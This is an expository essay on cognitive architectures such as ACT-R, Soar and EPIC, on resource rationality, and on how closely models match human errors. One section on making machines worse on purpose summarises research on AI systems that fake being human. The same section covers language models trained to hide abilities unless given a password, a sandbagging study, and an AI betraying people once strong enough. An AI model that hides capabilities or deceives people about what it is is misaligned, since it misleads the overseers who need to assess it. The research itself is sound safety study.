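So forgetting half the cities raises your score from 60% to 68%. Schooler and Hertwig also found a benefit from forgetting in ACT-R simulations. Some forgetting made the model more likely to recognise only one of the two cities, and it made differences in how quickly the model recognised them easier to use as a clue.

In a later chapter, Schooler calls forgetting a "performance-enhancing device". Whether it helps depends heavily on how accurate recognition is compared with further knowledge. If further knowledge were right 80% of the time and recognition only 60%, forgetting half the cities would cut the score from 80% to about 62%. Gaissmaier, Schooler and Mata (2008), in *An ecological perspective to cognitive limits*, likewise stress that simple strategies succeed when they suit both the environment and basic abilities such as recognition.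 A machine that kept every memory could get the same benefit by recording how often it had come across each city.

### Making the best of a limited mind

Rational analysis assumes very few limits on computation, so it can't explain errors that happen because thinking is hard. Lieder and Griffiths's extension, resource rationality, puts the cost of thinking into the calculation. Out of all the strategies that a given mind could actually carry out, the best is the one that maximises

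expected value of the result − expected cost of the thinking

In the talk *Humans* (2019), Griffiths used this to explain why people worry too much about sharks and plane crashes. If you judge an action by imagining a few outcomes, each as often as it really happens, you will usually miss rare disasters. In his example of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, you would need to imagine 38 pulls of the trigger to be 99.9% sure of including a fatal one (Griffiths gives about 51). You need far fewer if you imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how much they matter. If death counts 1,000 times as much as surviving, 99.5% of the pulls you imagine will be fatal, so one or two are enough. People who think this way will overestimate the chance of a shark attack, but they will make fewer fatal decisions for the same amount of thought.

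The same reasoning applies to the two-button experiment that Anderson and colleagues modelled, where people often choose each button about as frequently as it is correct. Lieder and Griffiths describe an analysis by Edward Vul and colleagues that treats this as deciding from a single imagined trial. In that experiment the method would be right on 82% of trials, which is worse than always choosing the better button. But it is quick, and Vul and colleagues calculated that imagining one trial is best if acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining. Higher stakes should make people think more and choose the better button more consistently, and experiments with larger payments have found this.

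Some limits may also be side effects of something useful. Lieder and Griffiths discuss models in which two tasks share the same internal representations. Sharing lets the mind learn faster, because what it learns on one task carries over to the other, but it also makes the tasks interfere with each other when someone does them together.

The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks this gives evolution too much credit. In *Kluge* (2008), he argues that the mind is a clumsy collection of parts that works well enough. Evolution modifies whatever is already there, which is why people walk upright on a spine that began as a four-legged animal's. Human memory finds things by context, whereas a computer can store each item at an address and fetch it exactly. A search engine combines the two by searching by context over exact storage. If that combination is possible, forgetting where you parked the car is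 a result of what evolution had to work with, rather than a clever compromise.

Marcus and a co-author argued in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article that limited computing power doesn't explain failures such as forgetting a ten-digit number. Musslick and Masís (2023) raise a similar puzzle in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*. People find recognising faces easy and arithmetic hard, but recognising a face takes far more computation than adding two numbers, so a shortage of computing power can't be the whole reason.

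Lieder and Griffiths reply that memory may suit the problems our ancestors had, such as finding their way and dealing with each other, better than it suits memorising ten-digit numbers. This is plausible, but it also shows how easy it is to defend the theory against contrary evidence. The psychologists Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that theories of the mind as a near-optimal reasoner have so many adjustable assumptions that no data could refute them. Resource rationality adds more adjustable assumptions, about costs and capacities. Lieder and Griffiths accept that careless use of the method could make irrational behaviour look sensible. They recommend measuring people's limits separately or, if that isn't possible, judging a model by how well it predicts things it was not designed to explain.

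Dimov (2020), in *Uncovering cognitive constraints is the bottleneck in resource-rational analysis*, argues that researchers have been slow to identify the mind's actual limits because even the simplest behaviour involves most of the mind, and that more work on cognitive architectures is the remedy. An architecture, in turn, allows too many explanations, and resource-rational analysis could help to choose among them by assuming that the mind is well designed. There is some risk of circularity if resource-rational analyses and architectures get their numbers from the same experiments.

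I think people are roughly resource-rational on some tasks and that nobody knows how far this extends. In one series of planning experiments that Lieder and Griffiths report, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and their steps matched the best strategy about 55% of the time.

If human limits are the best response to human resources, an artificial agent with different resources should have different limits. Soar's developers have done roughly this, borrowing ACT-R's activation formulas but not its small working memory.

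### Predicting people who make mistakes

Many practical tools need to forecast human performance, so they need models that fail roughly when people fail. A car maker wants to know how much a touchscreen will draw a driver's eyes from the road. Software that trains fighter pilots needs simulated opponents that can lose track of an aircraft, because opponents that never do would teach trainees the wrong tactics.

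For example, the telephone company NYNEX planned to give its operators new workstations that it expected to be faster. Wayne Gray, Bonnie John and Michael Atwood modelled the operators' work as a sequence of small mental and physical steps, each with a typical human duration. Their model predicted that the new workstations would be slower, and a field trial, which they published in 1993, confirmed this. The difference would have cost the company almost $2 million a year. The model relied on the same kind of assumption as ACT-R about how long people take to look, think and press keys, though it wasn't written in ACT-R.

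Reproducing the mechanism behind human errors is more useful for a design that doesn't exist yet, because the designer needs to predict how the errors will change. A model of the mechanism can predict, for example, that adding a level to a menu will make drivers look away from the road one more time. A model that makes random errors at a fixed rate can't predict this, but a program trained on enough records of human behaviour is a stronger alternative. When the situation is familiar and data are easy to collect, a tool may need only the right output. Random errors might be good enough for a simulated enemy pilot, and a designer can test a touchscreen on real drivers.

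Tutoring is the most widespread use of ACT-R's ideas. Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon built programs that follow a student's work and compare each step with production rules for the subject, including rules for common mistakes. If a student turns 3(x + 2) into 3x + 2, the program matches this to a rule that multiplies only the first term, and can give a hint. Developers write these faulty rules after seeing what students do, so the errors don't emerge from forgetting or a processing bottleneck.

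The largest trial tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a course that combines the software with ordinary lessons. John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation randomly assigned schools in seven US states to this course or their usual one, and published the results in 2014. There was no gain in the first year, but in the second, high school students who took the course scored 0.20 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. This is decent evidence for the course but almost none on whether ACT-R's limits are the right ones, because the schools using the tutor also had different textbooks and lesson organisation, and the trial didn't compare versions of the tutor with and without a human-like theory of memory.

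### Working out what people want

A machine that serves people has to infer what they want, often from what they do. Someone who loses at chess to a much weaker player may have lost on purpose, perhaps because the opponent is a child, or may have overlooked a move. A machine that assumed people always choose the best action for their goals would have to conclude that every bad player wants to lose.

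Griffiths argues that a future superintelligent system trying to work out what humans want should take their limits into account. For example, it should attribute our failure to cure cancer to limited abilities, not a lack of interest. Griffiths compares this with parenting two small children, whose strange behaviour makes sense only if you have some idea of how a toddler thinks. On this view, the best model of a person is an agent that pursues goals sensibly with limited resources.

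When Griffiths gave the talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked about people who eat too much sugar and fat despite knowing that it is bad for them. More computing power wouldn't help them, and Griffiths agreed that limited resources don't explain all such behaviour. This is a substantial concession, because temptation and habit are where it matters most whether a machine gives people what they choose or what they would choose on reflection. Lieder and Griffiths think habits can save effort, but that doesn't settle which choice the machine should respect.

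Limits also differ between people. As Lieder and Griffiths point out, a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold four. A system that helps individuals would need to estimate each person's limits, as learning software now estimates how quickly each student forgets.

An assistant needs a model of human limits but doesn't have to share them, just as a doctor can understand colour blindness without being colour-blind. That need supports research on human-like architectures as models of the user, but it gives no reason to slow down the assistant itself.

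### Making machines worse on purpose

Only the fifth reason calls for limits in the machine itself, even when it isn't meant to model people. Turing's machine made errors so that it would be accepted as human, and this kind of faking works. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time and then said which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its instructions described a character to play, and 36% of the time when they didn't. The instructions concerned personality and style more than arithmetic. A machine that succeeds this way also misleads people about what it is and what it can do, so it is a bad model for assistants that people rely on.

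Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed making artificial general intelligence safer by restricting its computing power and memory and having it perform worse on certain tasks, so that it doesn't exceed human abilities by several orders of magnitude. They survey human intellectual limits to decide which to copy, and suggest that some human biases may be worth including. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) describes the worry behind the proposal, that a system much more capable than people might not share human values, might be too advanced for us to understand, and might behave well only until it was strong enough to betray us.

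Human limits don't make people safe, though. Overconfidence is a well-documented human bias, and building it into a powerful machine would be a mistake. A system with the ability of one person could also run as thousands of copies. And a company that left the limits out would have a better product. The best reply to the first two points is to reproduce limits on memory and speed, leave out biases that only spoil judgement, and restrict the number of copies. Stopping companies from leaving the limits out would need regulation, which advocates of artificial stupidity do envisage.

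Trazzi and Yampolskiy did not test their recommendations. The closest thing to a test that I know of is a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues, which investigated whether developers can detect hidden abilities. They trained language models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A little more training, often on only a few good examples of the task, restored the full ability without the password. This kind of stupidity only hides an ability, as when Turing's machine gave a wrong sum. Restricting computing power should be harder to undo, but only while somebody controls the hardware.

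The AI company Conjecture has proposed building the limits into the design from the beginning. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gives the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", meaning systems whose reasoning people can follow and whose limits they know in advance. People could do this because they have long experience of managing minds that think and fail as ours do. Conjecture would train language models for narrow, predictable tasks, use them sparingly, and build larger systems out of components, rather than train one very capable model as the core of everything. This approach is closer in spirit to a cognitive architecture than to artificial stupidity, because the limits would come from how the parts fit together.

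Conjecture kept most of the technical details to itself, saying that other developers were racing to build systems as powerful as possible, and this made the plan hard for outsiders to evaluate. When Conjecture posted it on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that it had no connection to other safety research and would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Another liked that it was "really different from other approaches", given how little anyone knows about aligning AI. It is harder to judge whether a system made of parts that people understand can be capable enough to compete, and TacAir-Soar, with its handwritten rules, is not an encouraging precedent.

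## Do the models fail the way people do?

A model's mistakes are useful as evidence about the mind, or for predicting what users will do, only if people make similar ones. To check this, researchers give people and the model the same task and compare their response times or errors across conditions. They often report the match as R², the share of the variation in the human results that the model accounts for, where 1 is perfect. A model that is half a second too slow in every condition can still score 1 if R² is calculated as a squared correlation, so careful researchers also report the typical gap between the model's results and people's.

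### Facts that share a concept

ACT-R's best-known match with human performance is on the fan effect. In the original experiment, which John Anderson published in 1974, participants memorised sentences in which each person and place appeared once, twice or three times. This table compares people's response times for true sentences with those of the tutorial model, which took 1,084 milliseconds to respond to the sentence about the lawyer in the store. The human times are averages over both orders, so "1 and 2" also covers a person who appeared in two sentences and a place that appeared in one.

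| Sentences sharing the person and the place | People (seconds) | ACT-R (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 2 and 2 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.36 | 1.34 |

The model is off by about 22 milliseconds on average, and it slows down by about 250 milliseconds from the easiest condition to the hardest, as people do. It does this with very little freedom. Two of its parameters, the time factor F and the maximum link strength Sₘₐₓ, come from fitting, but for true sentences the equations for activation and recall time combine into

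T = F × e^(−Sₘₐₓ) × √(fan of person × fan of place)

F and Sₘₐₓ therefore act as a single adjustable number, and the equations determine the rest of the pattern. The modeller also chose the rules, but the rules, vision and hand movement together add the same 830 milliseconds to every condition.

The formula treats the two concepts in a sentence alike, but people don't always. Gabriel Radvansky and colleagues found in 1993 that extra associations slow people down only under some conditions. Several objects in one place cause less interference than one object in several places. Radvansky's explanation is that people can picture three things in one room as a single situation, but need three situations for one thing in three rooms.

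Anderson and Lynne Reder replied in 1999 that people can give the two cues unequal weights. With equal weights, going from one sentence to three multiplies the search time by 1.41 for either cue. If the object has a weight of 0.8 and the place 0.2, the factors are 1.74 for the object and 1.15 for the place. Unequal weights let the model fit the results, but they add another adjustable number. Radvansky (1999), in *The Fan Effect*, answered that the weights do less well on a broader range of results, and that the effect depends on how people organise the facts into situations.

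The weights, at least, could be tested. In *Differential fan effect and attentional focus*, Sohn, Anderson and colleagues (2004) had some participants concentrate on the people in the sentences and others on the places. The fan effect was larger for whichever one they concentrated on. The weights predict this result, which is hard to explain if only the number of situations matters.

It is less clear how far the formula applies beyond memorised lists. In *The fan effect in overlapping data sets and logical inference*, Kwok, West and Kelly applied it to a more complex task and faced the question of which memories count towards the fan. Most people know hundreds of facts about banks. With a fan of 100 and Sₘₐₓ at 1.6, the link from "bank" would have a strength of −3, so thinking of a bank would make every fact about banks harder to recall. The model works because the modeller counts only the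 facts from the experiment.

### Two tasks at once

ACT-R's serial bottleneck and EPIC's strategy of holding back a response can both explain why people respond late to the second of two signals that come close together. When the gap between the signals is short, shortening it by a millisecond adds about a millisecond to the delay. *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997), which introduced EPIC, concludes from the model's fit to the data that people can apply the rules for several tasks at once, and that the limits lie in perception and movement.

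The two accounts seem to make different predictions when one of the tasks gets harder. Eric Schumacher and colleagues tested this in 1999. People pressed a left-hand key for a high or low tone and then a right-hand key for the position of an O on a screen. In the hard version, the positions were assigned to the fingers in a scrambled order. If the decision about the O can't start until the decision about the tone is over, scrambling should slow the response to the O by the same amount however close together the signals are. If only the keypress has to wait, scrambling should slow it less when the signals are close together, because some of the extra decision time overlaps with the wait. Scrambling slowed the response by 150 milliseconds when the signals were a second apart and by only 100 when they were 50 milliseconds apart. When people answered the tone aloud, the delay fell from about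 90 milliseconds at the longer gap to about 40 at the shorter one.

Byrne and Anderson (2001), in *Serial Modules in Parallel*, got the same result from ACT-R, which fires only one rule at a time, so the result is weaker evidence for EPIC than it seemed. After ACT-R has chosen its response to the tone, the hand needs another 150 milliseconds to prepare the movement, and the central system can use that time to look up the finger for the O. Another rule, borrowed from EPIC's strategy, holds back the second keypress until the first is under way. Byrne and Anderson set the model's activations using only the results at the longest gap. The model matched the whole pattern with an R² of 0.98 when people pressed a key for the tone and 0.91 when they spoke.

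Schumacher's group also tested whether practice could remove the interference altogether. *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, 2001) reports in full the experiment with tones and positions that ACT-R's developers later modelled. In the first session that combined the tasks, doing both at once slowed responses by 121 milliseconds on the tone task and 46 on the position task. After about 2,000 trials of each task, with bonuses for speed, this slowdown had almost disappeared.

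The researchers then told the same people to always answer the tone first. The delay came back at short gaps, and errors on the position task rose from 2.6% to 12%. Instructions can therefore produce the delay in people who are able to avoid it, as EPIC's developers had argued. *On the Optimality of Serial and Parallel Processing* reports experiments that support this argument, in which people seemed to shift towards more parallel processing when short gaps became more likely.

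Schumacher and colleagues also tested the scrambled positions on 11 new people. By the sixth session, five of them were only about 14 milliseconds slower when they did both tasks at once, while four were still about 165 milliseconds slower. The researchers attribute the difference to daring and cautious ways of scheduling the tasks. But the people who slowed down most also tended to be slowest when they did one task by itself, so they may have learned less.

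ACT-R's explanation of the near-perfect results relies partly on the tone taking longer to recognise. Hazeltine and colleagues took away this advantage by making the visual signal harder to pick out, and people still did both tasks with very little delay. Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne, in *Learning to Achieve Perfect Timesharing*, calculated how much delay a serial bottleneck should cause even then. Suppose that each signal takes between 65 and 195 milliseconds to recognise, with all times in between equally likely, and that each task then needs a single 50-millisecond rule. A task has to wait only if its signal is ready less than 50 milliseconds after the other one. That happens on 31% of trials, and the average wait on those trials is 27 milliseconds, so the expected delay is

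0.31 × 27 ≈ 8.4 milliseconds

Hazeltine and colleagues had measured 19 milliseconds for the tone task and 1 for the visual task, an average of 10.

The same model reproduced a result that had puzzled Hazeltine's group. The correlation between a person's two response times was 0.03 when the tone came first, 0.20 when the signals came together and 0.24 when the visual signal came first. The model gave −0.04, 0.20 and 0.17. But it spreads the delay over both tasks, whereas in people nearly all of it falls on the tone task. And if its explanation of why a scrambled mapping is slower were right, people who learned the scrambled mapping first would have just as much trouble switching to the natural one, which its developers think very unlikely. They conclude that these experiments can't distinguish a brief bottleneck from none at all.

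Interference is much larger when both tasks take some thought. In one of Byrne and Anderson's own experiments, 34 students saw three digits, such as 3 4 7. They had to press a key to show whether the first two added up to the third, and say aloud the sum or product of the first and third. About half of them could answer in any order. Seeing the digits and giving the answers didn't require doing the tasks one at a time, yet the second answer took 57 milliseconds longer than the sum of the times for the two tasks done separately. Even the first answer was about half a second slower than when that task was done alone.

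In ACT-R, the first answer is slower because a model that has to keep track of two tasks divides the same total weight among more cues, so each search of memory takes longer. Byrne and Anderson estimated the parameters from the single tasks alone, and the model predicted the combined times with an R² of 0.96. The interference might have come from overloading people's memory for words and numbers, so Byrne and Anderson repeated the experiment with 44 students and replaced one of the arithmetic tasks with classifying visual patterns. The interference was as large as before, and the R² was 0.98.

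Byrne and Anderson don't claim to have disproved EPIC, because an EPIC model can always include a strategy of taking turns. They think students would be unlikely to choose a strategy that only made the session longer. But their students had hundreds of practice trials rather than thousands, and ACT-R itself predicts that enough practice would remove most of the interference.

The experiments rule out, at least for some people, a long bottleneck that persists after practice on simple tasks. They also show that something central limits people on harder tasks they have practised less. It is still unclear whether that limit is serial because, as Byrne and Anderson acknowledge, two decisions running in parallel with a shared, limited capacity could produce the same times.

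### A word puzzle in Soar

Soar has fewer tests of this kind. The clearest uses a model of the Remote Associates Test that Jule Schatz, Steven Jones and John Laird published in 2022. Each problem gives three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and asks for a word that goes with all of them, here "cheese". The model draws on large databases of word associations. The three words activate related words in Soar's semantic memory, and the model can search more than once.

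Schatz and colleagues reported an R² of 0.98 between how difficult the problems were for the model and for people. They concluded that difficulty depends mainly on whether the three words have links to the answer, how strong those links are relative to others, and whether the solver can make several attempts at retrieval. This is a convincing account of the test but weak evidence for Soar in particular. The associations are knowledge rather than part of the architecture, the spread of activation comes from ACT-R, and the explanation has little to do with impasses or chunking. They also compared several databases and memory settings, and the best of many variants will look somewhat better than it really is.

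### Predicting conditions the modellers had not seen

The Dynamic Stocks and Flows challenge in 2009 was a harder test because the modellers couldn't adjust their models to the data used to judge them. In the task, which Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick describe in *Cognitive Architectures, Model Comparison and AGI* (2010), a player tries to keep the water in a tank at a target level. On each of 100 turns, the environment adds some water, and the player decides how much to add or remove. This is surprisingly difficult. In an earlier study, fewer than half of a group of graduate students at an elite university could sketch how the level of a tank would change from graphs of its inflow and outflow.

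The organisers gave the modellers human data from conditions in which the inflow rose or fell smoothly. The models then had to predict the behaviour of 120 new people in five other conditions. In three of these, the inflow jumped in a repeating pattern, such as 1, 5, 1, 5, with random noise added in one case. In the other two, the player's decisions took effect only two or three turns later.

Nine teams entered. For each condition, the organisers measured how closely a model's distance from the target followed that of individual people, using both R² and the typical size of the error, which gave ten measures in all. They ranked the nine entries on each measure and added up the ranks, so the best possible total was 10 and the worst 90. The winner's total was 26 and the next three were 39, 40 and 41, so the order just behind the winner means very little.

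David Reitter's winning model, written in ACT-R, switched between exact calculation and rough estimation depending on which had worked better. By contrast, Marc Halbrügge, who also finished in the top three, used only two simple assumptions about how people solve the problem, because a simple model seemed more likely to carry over to new conditions.

All of the entries did badly in absolute terms, with no R² above 0.05 in any condition. This is partly because of how R² works: two players whose errors swing up and down out of step will correlate poorly even if they play in the same way. Errors were also enormous in the delayed conditions, where one model and a couple of the people missed the target by 40 million gallons.

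In the condition with a noisy alternating pattern, Lebiere and colleagues used correlations to score two abilities separately, correcting the current error and anticipating the next inflow. Most of the 40 people in that condition scored between 0.45 and 0.85 at correcting and between 0 and 0.4 at anticipating. Reitter's model scored over 0.9 at correcting, but its anticipation score was strongly negative because it was always one step behind the alternating inflow. A model by Iglesias and colleagues scored about 0.7 and 0.1, closest to the average person, but it behaved identically on every run. Halbrügge's model came closest to people in how it changed with practice and how much its runs varied. Each of these three models was the most human by some measure, and the organisers concluded that it is hard to name a best model in general.

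### How much a good fit proves

In a 2000 article, Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued that a good fit to data is, by itself, weak evidence for a theory. Readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those results, and whether there was reason to expect them. A theory with enough free parameters may be able to fit any plausible outcome. Neural networks trained on human choices can also fit those choices well, so a good fit can't show which architecture is right.

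ACT-R's models vary a lot by this standard. The fan-effect formula rules out a good deal, since no positive weights can make recognition faster as more facts share a concept. An ACT-R model of recall rules out much less, because its threshold is adjustable. Parameters can also differ between experiments. Byrne and Anderson's models of the 1999 experiments use the same facts linking positions to fingers, but the activations of the easy and hard versions are 3.8 and 2.3 in one model and 4.5 and 2.6 in the other. Different groups of people may well differ by that much, but the data that would show this are the data the models were fitted to.

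Another criticism is that architectures are really programming languages in which a modeller can write almost any program, so the program deserves the credit for a good fit. Jones and colleagues give the example of an ACT-R model that should eat if it is hungry and otherwise drink if it is thirsty. The modeller can write rules that search memory for hunger and then, if that fails, for thirst. Or the modeller can define hunger and thirst as slightly similar and use a single search that returns the closest match. Both programs make the same choice most of the time, but the single search is quicker when the model isn't hungry, and with enough noise it will sometimes make a hungry model drink. The architecture doesn't specify which program people use.

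Jones and colleagues think it is harder to "cheat" in ACT-R than in Soar, because ACT-R limits working memory. But a modeller can get around the limit by packing extra information into one buffer.

Cooper and Shallice (1995), in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, add the problem of irrelevant specification. To get a program to run, its writers must settle every detail, including many that the theory doesn't cover and no experiment tests. Cooper and Shallice also argue that Newell had no adequate answer to the problems that troubled psychology's grand theories of the 1930s. They call Soar "ill specified" as a psychological theory and conclude that it does not stand up well to empirical testing. Soar has changed a great deal since then, but irrelevant specification is a problem for any architecture. Despite their criticisms, Cooper and Shallice think unified theories are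 possible, given rigorous testing and a lot of methodological care.

Like Newell, Meyer and Kieras (1997) think in *Precis to A Practical Unified Theory of Cognition and Action* that unified theories solve this problem, because a single set of mechanisms has to account for many of psychology's perhaps 3,000 reliable regularities, 29 of which are about typing from a written text. This reply requires modellers to reuse their settings, and they sometimes do. Byrne and Anderson modelled one of their arithmetic experiments with the rules, facts and parameters from their model of an earlier one, and got an R² of 0.98. They changed only the parameter F, which they lowered from 0.85 to 0.65 because the new students were faster.

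Predicting new conditions is a stronger reply, because even a flexible model can't be adjusted to fit the data if its settings are fixed before the data arrive. Byrne and Anderson did this when they predicted performance on combined tasks from performance on single ones. The Dynamic Stocks and Flows entries did it too, with much worse results, but those results are more informative than a good fit to known data would have been.

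Brain imaging can also test a model against data that the modeller didn't use. ACT-R's developers link each module to a brain region, so a model that matches response times also predicts when each region should be active. In 2010 Jelmer Borst, Niels Taatgen and colleagues used an existing model to predict activity in five regions before they scanned anyone. Participants alternated between subtraction and typing, and the hard version of each task required them to remember something between steps, such as whether they had borrowed a ten. ACT-R can hold only one such intermediate result at a time, so the model slows down sharply when both tasks are hard.

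The scans supported the most important prediction, that this would show up in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain. Some other predictions failed, which shows that evidence can count against the theory, although a modeller can also blame a failed prediction on the link between a module and a brain region and leave the module unchanged.

In a 2025 paper on forgetting and the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are especially active at rest, Andrea Stocco's group tested whether one of ACT-R's parameters corresponds to anything outside the behaviour it is estimated from. They estimated how fast each of 33 people forgot word pairs and similar material, and scanned their brains while they rested. The pattern of connections in the scans predicted speed of forgetting with a correlation of 0.78 in people whose data weren't used to fit the prediction.

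This suggests that the parameter measures something real about a person. But 33 people is a small sample, and correlations between brain scans and behaviour often shrink in larger ones. The result is also weak evidence that ACT-R's equation for forgetting is right, since any theory that ranked the same people in roughly the same order would have done about as well.

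## How architectures have been compared, graded and surveyed

A good fit to one experiment shows little about an architecture meant to explain everything people do, so some researchers have tried to judge architectures as a whole. They have graded them against lists of abilities, counted and classified them, and looked for a core that the best-known designs share.

### The Newell Test

In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere proposed the Newell Test, a set of 12 criteria for judging theories of the mind, drawn from two overlapping lists that Newell made in 1980 and 1990. Newell had complained that psychologists rarely asked whether a mind built to their theories could work. For example, theories of short-term memory each put some limit on how much people can hold in mind, but nobody had shown that a person with that limit could still behave intelligently. Anderson and Lebiere add that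 a theory can predict exactly which items people recall from a list and still be wrong, if it also implies that people can't follow a story as they read it.

An architecture that builds in human limits has to produce human mistakes without ruling out human abilities. Anderson and Lebiere think ACT-R meets this condition. Its short-term forgetting comes from the decay of activation, and models with decay can still do complicated tasks.

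Anderson and Lebiere tried to give each criterion a question with an objective answer. For language, they suggested a reading comprehension test like those used in schools. For learning, they used a standard division into five kinds: memory for facts, memory for events, skills, conditioning, and priming, in which recent exposure to something makes it easier to process. Newell had also required a mind to use symbols, which would have settled a long-running argument with neural-network researchers by definition. Anderson and Lebiere replaced this with the ability to combine different pieces of knowledge. They found no good measure for development or evolution and admitted that those grades were largely subjective.

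They graded ACT-R and what they called classical connectionism, a family of neural networks from the mid-1980s onwards that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units.

| Criterion | Question | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible behaviour | Can it in principle compute anything, but with human-like breakdowns? | Mixed | Better |
| Real time | Can it respond as fast as people do? | Worse | Best |
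| Adaptive behaviour | Does its behaviour work in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does it perform as its knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
| Dynamic behaviour | Can its agents cope with an unpredictable environment? | Mixed | Better |
| Combining knowledge | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Language | Could it take a reading test? | Better | Worse |
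| Consciousness | Can it explain effects such as subliminal perception, and their purpose? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Does it cover the five kinds of human learning? | Better | Better |
| Development | Can it explain how children's abilities change? | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Does it relate to how the mind evolved? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts correspond to parts of the brain? | Best | Worse |

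These grades show each theory's relative strengths and weaknesses, not which theory is better. Anderson and Lebiere originally gave letter grades to ACT-R alone, but reviewers persuaded them to add a second theory. They felt they couldn't fairly grade their own theory against a rival, so they ranked the 12 criteria separately for each theory, from the one it met best to the one it met worst. Every theory therefore gets one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", however good it is overall. A "better" for connectionism on language means only that language is one of its stronger areas.

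ACT-R is strongest at modeling behavior in real time because every step in its models has a duration. Anderson and Lebiere report that undergraduates in their classes predicted absolute response times without estimating any parameters. Connectionist models often converted computing steps to seconds arbitrarily. Connectionism is strongest in its fit with the brain, although critics doubt that real neurons could run its main training method.

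Nobody had shown that either theory worked with a large amount of knowledge. Neural networks tended to overwrite old knowledge when they learned something new. ACT-R's equations are meant to find the right fact in a huge store, but no ACT-R model had nearly as much knowledge as a person. One researcher was loading a dictionary-like database of more than 400,000 chunks into ACT-R, but hadn't yet analysed the results.

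Some of the grades are now out of date. Anderson and Lebiere remarked that connectionist models were hardly ready to take the SAT, the US college entrance exam, but large neural networks now do very well on it.

Newell's list also leaves out how closely a theory fits experimental data. It covers what a mind has to be able to do, so a system could meet all 12 criteria without resembling a human mind. In their reply to commentators, Anderson and Lebiere suggested giving half the total weight to accurate predictions and half to criteria like Newell's.

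### What the commentators said

James McClelland, a founder of the connectionist approach, and three colleagues agreed that the aim should be one set of principles for all of cognition. But they thought it better to study a few areas closely than to try to cover everything at once, because small failures can be very informative. In 1981 McClelland and David Rumelhart published a model of why letters are easier to recognise inside words. It fitted the data fairly well, but the psychologist Dominic Massaro showed that the exact form of its predictions was wrong. The problem was that the model contained no randomness until it chose a response. Adding randomness throughout fixed this, and McClelland's group came to regard it as a general principle. A researcher trying to meet 12 criteria might have accepted the rough fit and missed the problem.

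McClelland's group also criticised an ACT-R model of how children learn the English past tense, which Anderson and Lebiere had presented as one of their successes. The model begins by either recalling a verb's past tense or copying the pattern of another verb. With practice, the copying turns into a general rule for adding "-ed". The model then overuses the rule, as children do when they say "keeped", until its memory of the exceptions is strong enough to override it.

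Only one ACT-R rule can produce a given past tense. Either the general rule applies or the model retrieves the exception from memory, so "kept" gains nothing from sharing its final "t" sound with regular forms such as "liked". But 59% of irregular English past tenses end in "d" or "t", which suggests that people do benefit from the resemblance. In a neural network, the connections that add the "t" to "like" also help produce "kept". This is a good argument against letting one rule at a time determine the output, at least for forming words.

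Anderson and Lebiere accepted that their model's treatment of sound was too simple. They hoped combining it with a more detailed ACT-R model of pronunciation would solve the problem, but nobody had yet combined the two. On the wider disagreement, they replied that every theory is an approximation, and that where to improve it first is a question of strategy. They thought a rough fit to many varied results constrains a theory more than an exact fit to a few.

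Niels Taatgen, who built the past-tense model with Anderson, objected that the Newell Test rewards theories for what they cover and hardly penalises them for what they fail to rule out. He argued that a theory of language should also imply that some languages are impossible. He says ACT-R wouldn't allow a language in which common words are regular and rare ones irregular, because a speaker wouldn't use the exceptions often enough to remember them. He also wanted modellers to show how a person could have learned each piece of knowledge in a model, or else show that everyone has it.

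Anderson and Lebiere recommended Taatgen's changes but had no interest in a pass-or-fail test. They recalled that when people asked Simon whether a theory was wrong, he usually replied that of course it was, and that the useful question was how to improve it. This is reasonable for people developing a theory but less helpful to an outsider deciding whether to believe one. Taatgen's version of the test would be more useful for that because it limits how much a modeller can adjust.

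Richard Young criticised the first criterion, flexible behaviour, which Anderson and Lebiere had interpreted as being able to compute anything a computer can. An architecture that can do this can also imitate any pattern of human data, which is what its critics complain about. Young proposed judging an architecture by how much a programmer has to work against it. If a model mostly follows the architecture's own tendencies, the architecture deserves the credit or blame for the result, but if the programmer has to override them, the programmer does. In a good theory of people, tasks that people find easy should then be easy to model. Anderson and Lebiere preferred this to their own interpretation, though Young hadn't explained how to measure it.

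By this standard, ACT-R would lose marks on dealing with every unread message, because programmers have to stop it from retrieving the same message again.

Others thought Anderson and Lebiere had chosen a weak opponent. Ron Sun, who developed CLARION, argued that hybrid systems can avoid overwriting old knowledge by giving different tasks to different networks. Stephen Grossberg made a similar case for his own networks, which he designed to learn quickly without forgetting. Paul Verschure graded his robot-control architecture, DAC, without quotas and gave it three marks of "best", five of "better", two of "mixed" and two of "worse". Such favorable grades are a good argument for Anderson and Lebiere's quotas. Laird also used no quotas when he graded Soar against a list based on Newell's, but he was stricter.

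### Other yardsticks

Sun published his own list of requirements in 2004. *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction* (2025) summarises three of them. An architecture should handle everyday activities, draw on cognitive science without getting lost in the details, and avoid complicated mechanisms that would create a sharp break between people and other animals. The last requirement is unusual, since most designers start from abilities that only people have, and it is hard to say how anyone would grade an architecture on it.

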